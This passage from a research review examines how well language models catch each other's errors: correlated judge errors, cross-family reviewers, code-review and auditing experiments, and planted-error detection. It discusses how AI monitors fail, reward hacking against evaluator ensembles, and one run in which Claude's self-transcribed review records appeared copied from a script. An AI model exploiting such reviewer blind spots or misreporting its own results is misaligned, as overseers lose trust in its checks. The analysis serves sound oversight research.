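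Replacing one of the two lenient reviewers can help even if the new one makes many of the same mistakes. If the replacement misses 20% of defects, the other still misses 30%, and the correlation remains 0.39, about 13% of defects will get past both, down from 17%. The improvement comes entirely from the new reviewer's lower miss rate. At the same correlation, a less capable, unrelated reviewer that missed 35% of defects would make the result worse.

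The same calculation applies to an author and a single reviewer. If each would make a mistake on 20% of items and their mistakes correlate at 0.39, the reviewer shares

0.20 + 0.39 × 0.80 = 0.51

or about half, of the author's mistakes. With independent mistakes it would share only a fifth. A reviewer may still detect a mistake that it would have made itself, because checking is sometimes easier than solving. Testing whether a completed Sudoku grid follows the rules, for example, takes far less work than filling it in. Lu and colleagues found that review improved results more in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as producing it. When models reviewed their own solutions, however, the improvement was small on every kind of task.

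### Nine judges with two effective votes

The correlation of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two statements and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli gave 1,000 items to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. 100 people had labeled each item, and Kohli counted a judge's answer as an error when it differed from the most common human label. The correlation between two judges' errors, averaged over all pairs of judges, was 0.391.

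Kohli converts this correlation into an effective number of judges, using a formula from survey sampling. Suppose k judges have errors of equal variance σ², with an average correlation of φ between pairs. The variance of their average error is

σ² · (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

For n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For the nine judges, this is

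n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

The nine judges therefore reduce random error about as much as two independent ones would. Five judges with the same average correlation are already equivalent to 1.95 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, Qwen3-32B. In a simulation with the same individual error rates but independent errors, the majority was right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even a rule that let any one judge raise an objection would have failed on those 51 items. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

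Some of this is due to the task, since people often disagree about natural language inference and an answer that differs from the majority's may be reasonable. But the effective number rose only to 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people had agreed. Kohli estimates that panels of people would have an effective number of about 5.8 on the same task. That estimate assumes people answer any given item independently of one another, so it is probably too high for panels whose members share training or habits.

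Kohli also tested the nine judges on RewardBench, where they chose the better of two answers. The effective number was 1.99. The majority was right 92.7% of the time, and the best single judge was right 95.5%. This does not mean that one judge is always the safer choice, because a developer would need correct labels to know which judge is best. Asking the judges to reason before answering the inference questions raised the correlation to 0.456. Kohli did not test code review and notes that the correlation may differ there.

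### Whether an unrelated reviewer catches more

The fourth premise is the one that developers can act on most easily, by choosing a reviewer from another family. Its best support again comes from Lu and colleagues. They measured the benefit of a reviewer as

gain = share of approved solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct

When the strongest models acted as reviewers, and the model that wrote the solution kept trying until the reviewer approved, accuracy improved most if the two models came from different families. It improved less if they came from the same family, and hardly at all if a model reviewed its own work. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, a reviewer was more likely to approve wrong solutions when the other model's solutions were generally similar to its own.

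The difference in gain partly reflects how accurate the solutions were before review. Suppose a strong reviewer approves 95% of correct solutions and 50% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them. If 90% of its own solutions are right, review raises accuracy to 94.5% among approved solutions, a gain of 4.5 points. If a weaker model from another family is right 50% of the time, the same review raises accuracy to 65.5%, a gain of 15.5 points. A strong model can therefore look much more useful when it reviews another model's work than when it reviews its own, even if it judges both by the same standard. The finding about similarity does not depend on this measure, but accuracy could still influence it if similar models also tend to make mistakes of similar difficulty.

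Lu and colleagues propose another reason for the small gains from self-review. Reasoning models often check their work while solving a problem, which leaves fewer errors for a separate review to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1% to 2% of the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models' solutions. This explanation does not require models to favor their own answers, but it leads developers to the same practical conclusion, that a second check by the same model adds little.

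Kim and colleagues also found that related models share more errors, but the size of the effect depended on the leaderboard. On HuggingFace, two models that had both failed a question were 6.6 percentage points more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, and a further 7.6 points if they had the same base architecture. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Agreement on wrong answers was about 13.5 points higher when both models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Switching to a reviewer from another strong developer may therefore remove only a small part of the overlap in errors.

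Even models from different developers can give the same wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Kohli found little difference between related and unrelated judges. On natural language inference, same-family pairs had correlations only 0.047 higher on average. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the assumed miss rate of 20%, a difference of 0.047 changes the share of defects that two reviewers both miss by less than one percentage point. The family difference was larger on RewardBench, at 0.109, which would change the share by 1.7 points. The panel had only two same-family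 pairs, so neither difference is precise.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found that newer models share errors in a specialised field. They gave 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was correct on only 84.3%, below the 90.5% that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored alone.

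The 87% may not be comparable with the 60% on HELM, which is calculated from pairs of models. For example, if the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, any question that only one model failed would score 100%. Manrique and colleagues also found that models' answers clustered by ability rather than by developer, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is weaker evidence about shared errors, because the clustering also reflects agreement on correct answers. Gemini and Claude Opus 4.5 were accurate enough that both must have been right on at least 77% of the questions.

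The clearest null result on whether models of the same family make more similar errors comes from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026). Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 15 models with public weights and 3 to 72 billion parameters to estimate quantities that nobody could be expected to know exactly. They calculated each model's average error on each question, in powers of ten. These errors correlated at 0.833 between models of the same family and 0.825 between models of different families, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.36). The correlation was higher between models of the same family and generation, at 0.871 compared with 0.824 for other pairs (p = 0.02).

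This result does not make self-review look safer. When Fortuna and Bertalanič compared individual answers instead of averages, errors correlated at 0.906 between two answers from the same model and at 0.591 between two answers from different models. Three rounds of discussion between copies of a model made their answers almost identical but left their shared error unchanged. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams made of copies of each one. The models were small and were estimating rather than reviewing, so the numbers may not apply to reviewers. But they suggest that whether the reviewer is the same model may matter much more than whether it is from the same family.

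All these correlations come from models answering questions or choosing between answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examines errors in marking work against a list of criteria. It compares GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Jev, a classifier that assigns probabilities to the permitted verdicts and writes no explanation. When Jev was most confident but disagreed with human judgment, the language models gave the same verdict as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For a second such classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

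The errors were therefore not independent, even though the judges differed in design and developer. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested a system in which a classifier decided the cases it was confident about and a language model decided the rest. This improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when they used the human labels to choose the confidence threshold. Some of the shared errors may reflect a stricter standard than people's, since Jev and all three language models gave lower average marks than people did on six of the seven sets of graded ratings.

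The fourth premise therefore gives much better support for replacing a model that reviews its own output than for replacing a related reviewer with a model from another developer. If strong models share errors across developers, the case against relying on a single related reviewer also applies, somewhat less strongly, to relying on any single model. An outside reviewer may still be less lenient, but it may also miss what the model that wrote the output overlooked.

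Adding reviewers cannot reveal a mistake that all of them make. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this for numerical scores in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Suppose two reviewers give a patch 8 and 7 out of 10. The patch may deserve 7.5, with each reviewer off by half a point, or it may deserve 3, with both overrating it by at least 4 points because they missed the same vulnerability. The scores and the disagreement between them are the same in both cases, so a developer cannot use them to determine which is true.

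Shared errors also do more damage when an author produces many drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, because that draft may be the one that benefits most from the reviewers' common mistake. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions about how errors are distributed, the upper limit on the expected overrating grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of drafts, so going from 4 drafts to 64 raises it by a factor of about 1.7.

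Detecting a shared error requires information from outside the group of reviewers, such as a test suite or a person's assessment. That source can also be wrong, and its random mistakes will look like errors common to all the reviewers. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures with independent errors can correct for this, and recommend measures that work differently, such as an exact test and a separate judge. Two closely related language models would be a poor choice, because they might share the error they are supposed to reveal.

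## Experiments in which one model reviews another's work

Programmers already use one company's model to check another's code. OpenAI, for example, has released a plug-in for calling its coding agent, Codex, from inside Anthropic's Claude Code, as Song (2026) notes in *When Does a Second Model Help?* Several recent experiments test such arrangements directly by giving a reviewer a finished piece of work and measuring how much the review improves the result or how many errors the reviewer finds.

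### Claude and GPT-5.5 as writers and reviewers

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as writer and reviewer. They used 116 medium and hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench and checked each program with hidden tests. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run code, and had to return a complete program.

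| Writer | Reviewer | Final programs that passed | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Both reviewers significantly improved GPT-5.5's drafts, but GPT-5.5 made Claude's drafts significantly worse. The reviewer unrelated to the writer did better than the related one only on GPT-5.5's drafts. If the relationship between writer and reviewer were the main influence, the unrelated reviewer should have done better on both sets.

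The four reviewed conditions allow a rough comparison between the effect of the reviewer's skill and the effect of its relation to the writer. Averaged over both writers, 90.5% of programs passed when Claude was the reviewer and 83.6% when GPT-5.5 was, a difference of 6.9 points. When the two models reviewed their own drafts, 87.9% of programs passed, compared with 86.2% when they reviewed each other's, a difference of 1.7 points in favour of self-review. The reviewer's skill therefore seems to have mattered much more than whether it had written the draft.

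GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two-thirds of its own failing programs in self-review, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a model simply approves its own work. It may still have been lenient towards some of the 12 programs it didn't fix, but Xiang and colleagues do not report how many of these it returned unchanged and how many it tried to fix without success.

Part of the asymmetry comes from the quality of the drafts. If a share p of drafts work, and the reviewer fixes a share f of the failing ones and breaks a share r of the working ones, then

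change in pass rate = (1 − p)·f − p·r

Review raises the pass rate only if the share of failing drafts it fixes, divided by the share of working drafts it breaks, is greater than the ratio of working to failing drafts. This threshold is 83/33, or about 2.5, for GPT-5.5's drafts and 106/10, or 10.6, for Claude's. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, it fixed 64% of the failing ones and broke 7% of the working ones, a ratio of about 9. The same rates on Claude's drafts would have lowered the pass rate by about one point. GPT-5.5's actual ratio on Claude's drafts was only 2.4, so the quality of those drafts does not explain the whole drop in their pass rate.

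### Rewriting instead of approving

The final pass rate depended far more on which model reviewed the draft than on which model wrote it. The pass rates of the two sets of drafts differed by almost 20 points, but after review by either GPT-5.5 or Claude, they differed by less than two. After Claude's review, programs also passed about as often as those Claude wrote alone. These results would be expected if the reviewer largely solved the problem again, using the draft as a starting point.

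The prompt made this likely because the reviewer had to return the original program if it was correct and an improved one otherwise, but did not have to decide separately whether to intervene. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced Claude's working method for calculating medians with one that failed. In another, it deleted a check that its own working program needed for an edge case.

From reading such cases, Xiang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 tends to rewrite the whole program when it is uncertain, while Claude tends to repair one part of the draft. They did not count rewrites to check this. They suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether the program needs changing. A reviewer that can only approve or reject a program cannot break a working one, but it can still wrongly reject it.

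In at least one case, Claude fixed a GPT-5.5 draft by removing formatting marks that had stopped the evaluator from reading the program. Without a count of such non-programming fixes, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from finding errors in the code.

The experiment tested only one pair of models, and Claude was both the better writer and the better reviewer, so the researchers cannot fully separate the effect of role order from that of ability. Working alone, Claude also took 86 seconds per task, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5. It may have checked more of its work while writing, which would leave less for a review to find, as Lu and colleagues suggested for reasoning models. Claude working alone cost about $0.23 per task, while a GPT-5.5 draft with a Claude review cost $0.44 and passed slightly less often.

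### Auditing a judge's reasoning

A second model can also check a judge's verdict. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, gave a judge multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro with an added cue that might mislead it. The cue was a claim that most people or leading experts favoured an option, a statement of the user's opinion, or irrelevant information. An auditor received the same question and cue, plus the judge's reasoning and answer, and gave the final answer. The auditor's prompt did not mention bias.

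Qwen2.5-72B was the judge in every chain except the same-family one, where the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B answered first and Qwen2.5-72B audited. The table shows the share of final answers that were correct, with 200 questions per cue.

| Auditor | Majority view | Expert view | Irrelevant detail | User's opinion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (same family) | 83.5% | 74.0% | 92.7% | 72.5% | 80.7% |
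| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% | 82.4% |
| GLM-5 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% | 77.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5% | 62.0% | 90.5% | 82.5% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 58.5% | 79.0% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% | 60.5% |

Wang and colleagues' results do not establish their conclusions that the auditor needs to be a different model from the judge and that same-family auditing is not enough. The same-family chain had a higher average than four of the five chains with outside auditors, but it started from a weaker judge, so the comparison does not show whether same-family auditing is better or worse. In a fair test, a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-72B, another model from its family and outside models of similar ability would each check Qwen2.5-72B's answers.

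A model can resist a cue well when it works alone and still be a poor auditor. When the cue claimed a majority view, Kimi-K2.5 answered 87.5% of the questions correctly on its own, but only 40.0% when auditing Qwen2.5-72B's answers. Accepting every one of those answers would have given about 83%, so Kimi-K2.5 must have replaced correct answers with wrong ones on at least 43% of the questions.

The audit prompt may have caused some of these mistakes. It asks which response is better and specifies "A or B" as the answer format, although MMLU-Pro questions normally have up to ten options. An auditor that followed this instruction literally would do badly even if its judgement was sound.

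As in the coding experiment, the last model largely determined the result. Wang and colleagues arranged the same six models in a longer chain, in three orders, using the majority-view cue. The chain scored 39.0% with Kimi-K2.5 last, 61.5% with GLM-5 last and 83.5% with Qwen2.5-72B last. Each score was within four points of the last model's score as the only auditor. Earlier reviews therefore added little protection when the last reviewer could overrule them.

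Outside auditors looked better in a separate test, where judges chose between two responses after the user had stated a preference. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with the human label only 25.5% of the time on its own. With the five outside auditors, the rate rose to between 45.0% and 53.0%, compared with 40.5% for the same-family chain. But GPT-4o scored 58.5% without seeing Qwen's reasoning, so replacing the judge with GPT-4o would have worked better than any of the auditing chains.

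### Finding planted errors

Song studied a more conventional kind of review, in which the reviewer lists problems and leaves the work unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, it planted five errors in each item, 150 in all. Claude and three outside models then searched for the errors in 900 review sessions. A program matched the problems they reported to the planted errors by location, keywords and type of error.

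The main score was F1, calculated as

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision, the share of reported problems that match a planted error, and recall, the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds. GPT-5.4 had the highest average F1, at 32.3%, compared with 28.6% for Claude in a new session and 24.0% for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the outside models differed significantly from Claude. The scores are low partly because the method counts reports of real but unplanted errors as false alarms.

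The difference was clearer when two reviews were combined. Two Claude reviews together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 (56.7%). The gain of 14 percentage points was statistically significant (95% confidence interval: 6.7 to 22.0 points).

GPT-5.4's ability could account for much of this gain. Its single review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 items for which every session had succeeded. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference of 4.1 points that was not statistically significant. The experiment supports adding a strong outside reviewer, but it does not show that a mixed pair is better than two reviews by that outside model.

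Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. Of the 85 errors that at least one model found, both found only 35. Both missed another 65, compared with about 54 if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses was about 0.31. Some errors were probably hard for any reviewer, which would produce a positive correlation even between unrelated models.

Of the outside models' false alarms, 9.4% came from gaps in their knowledge, according to a keyword count that nobody checked by hand. In most of these cases, the model claimed that a real tool or feature did not exist.

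The planted errors limit what the experiment can show about self-review. In a real review chain, the errors that reach the reviewer are ones the author failed to notice, and another copy of the same model may well miss them too. Claude planted the errors in this experiment, so they may not be the kinds it tends to miss, and the experiment could understate the value of an outside reviewer. Claude may also be good at finding the kinds of error it would think to plant.

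### Weaknesses in the records

Song's results need independent replication. Song is the only author of this paper and of the earlier preprints that supply its same-model results, and those preprints have not been peer reviewed. Claude wrote the items, planted the errors, reviewed the items and transcribed its own reviews into the result files. The files do not include Claude's raw output, so nobody can check the transcriptions against it.

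Song's audit found that in one of the three runs in which Claude reviewed work in its original session, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the result files. Song excluded that run, along with 14 failed sessions by outside models, and describes the remaining Claude records as "unverified rather than known to be clean".

The automatic matching adds further uncertainty. A finding with the right line number counts as a success even if it describes the wrong problem. In the first run, 20 of the 30 fresh-session Claude reviews were in English, while the matching keywords were in Korean, so the program may have missed some correct findings. The comparison between pairs also uses one of the better combinations of runs. Claude's three fresh-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across all combinations, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors,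 and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.

Song also checked the idea on existing results from ReaLMistake, a benchmark of errors in model responses. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by Claude 3 Opus changed recall by only 0.5 points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.2. Those results came from older models, which judged only whether a response contained an error, and so do not rule out a gain in the main experiment.

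### Review in a fresh context

In fresh-context review, a model reviews work in a new session that contains the work but not the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared this method with other ways of having Claude Opus 4.6 review its own work, on the same 30 items.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work | 28.6% |
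| Same session | The work and the conversation that produced it | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The work and the original request | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The conversation and the first review | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper reported that a fresh session was significantly better than all three alternatives. That result came from the first of three runs, in which the fresh session scored 37.2% and the same session 25.7%. In the second run, the fresh session scored lower than the same session (25.0% against 28.6%). After Song excluded the suspect run and averaged the others, the difference of 1.5 points was not significant (p = 0.26). It would have been significant with that run included (p = 0.043).

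The advantage over a second review in the same session remains significant (p = 0.004), but it may not come entirely from the conversation history. The prompt for the second review included an instruction to focus on parts Claude had not mentioned before. This instruction could encourage weaker findings, and it could lower the score if Claude left out errors it had already reported.

The same-session reviewer also saw both the original request and the conversation, while the fresh-session reviewer saw neither. Comparing same-session review with the fresh-session review that included the request better isolates the effect of the conversation. In that comparison, same-session review scored higher, at 27.1% versus 23.8%. Song did not test this difference for significance, and the prompts were worded differently, but the result gives no sign that the conversation made the review worse.

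### Why presentation had larger effects elsewhere

These results seem to conflict with those of Khullar and colleagues, who found that judges became much more lenient when the same patch appeared in their own turn. Differences in design could explain this. The leniency was strongest when the judge had generated the work itself. Song's reviewers looked for errors that Claude had added in separate sessions, so even in the same-session condition the reviewer had not made those errors in the conversation.

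The reviewers also had different tasks. A judge that rates work from 0 to 10 can be lenient by giving a high score despite noticing a problem. Song asked reviewers to look for errors in five areas, such as factual accuracy and internal consistency, and to give the location of each error. These instructions may make a model examine the work whether or not the work appears to be its own. Song's experiment was also noisier. Scores for the same fresh-session condition varied by 13.5 points between runs, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

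Tsui provides some evidence that a request to check a text can work independently of who seems to have written it. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Tsui compared the activations produced by an error in the model's own turn with those produced by the same error in a user's message. The average difference gave a direction in activation space. Subtracting this direction as the model processed its own error made the model more likely to correct it, but random changes of the same size generally had little effect.

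Adding "Wait" after an error also prompts corrections, but it barely moved the activations along this direction, so the two methods seem to work through largely separate mechanisms. A detailed review request may act more like "Wait", in which case moving the work to a new session would add little. The experiment cannot show whether the direction represents authorship or only position in the conversation, because authorship and position always changed together.

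Reasoning may reduce the benefit of a new session in the same way. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time after an error in its own turn. This rose to 79.3% when Tsui added "Wait" and to 89.4% with reasoning on. Song does not report how much Claude reasoned before its reviews, so reasoning remains a possible explanation for the small difference.

Tsui measured the blind spot with inserted errors, so its size is also a poor guide to how much a new session would help in practice. Models caught few of their own uncorrected errors when Tsui moved those errors to a user's message, and a gain that small would be hard to detect in an experiment with 30 items. A better test would use a larger set of a model's own uncorrected errors and have the model rate the work and list its faults, once in the original session and once in a new one.
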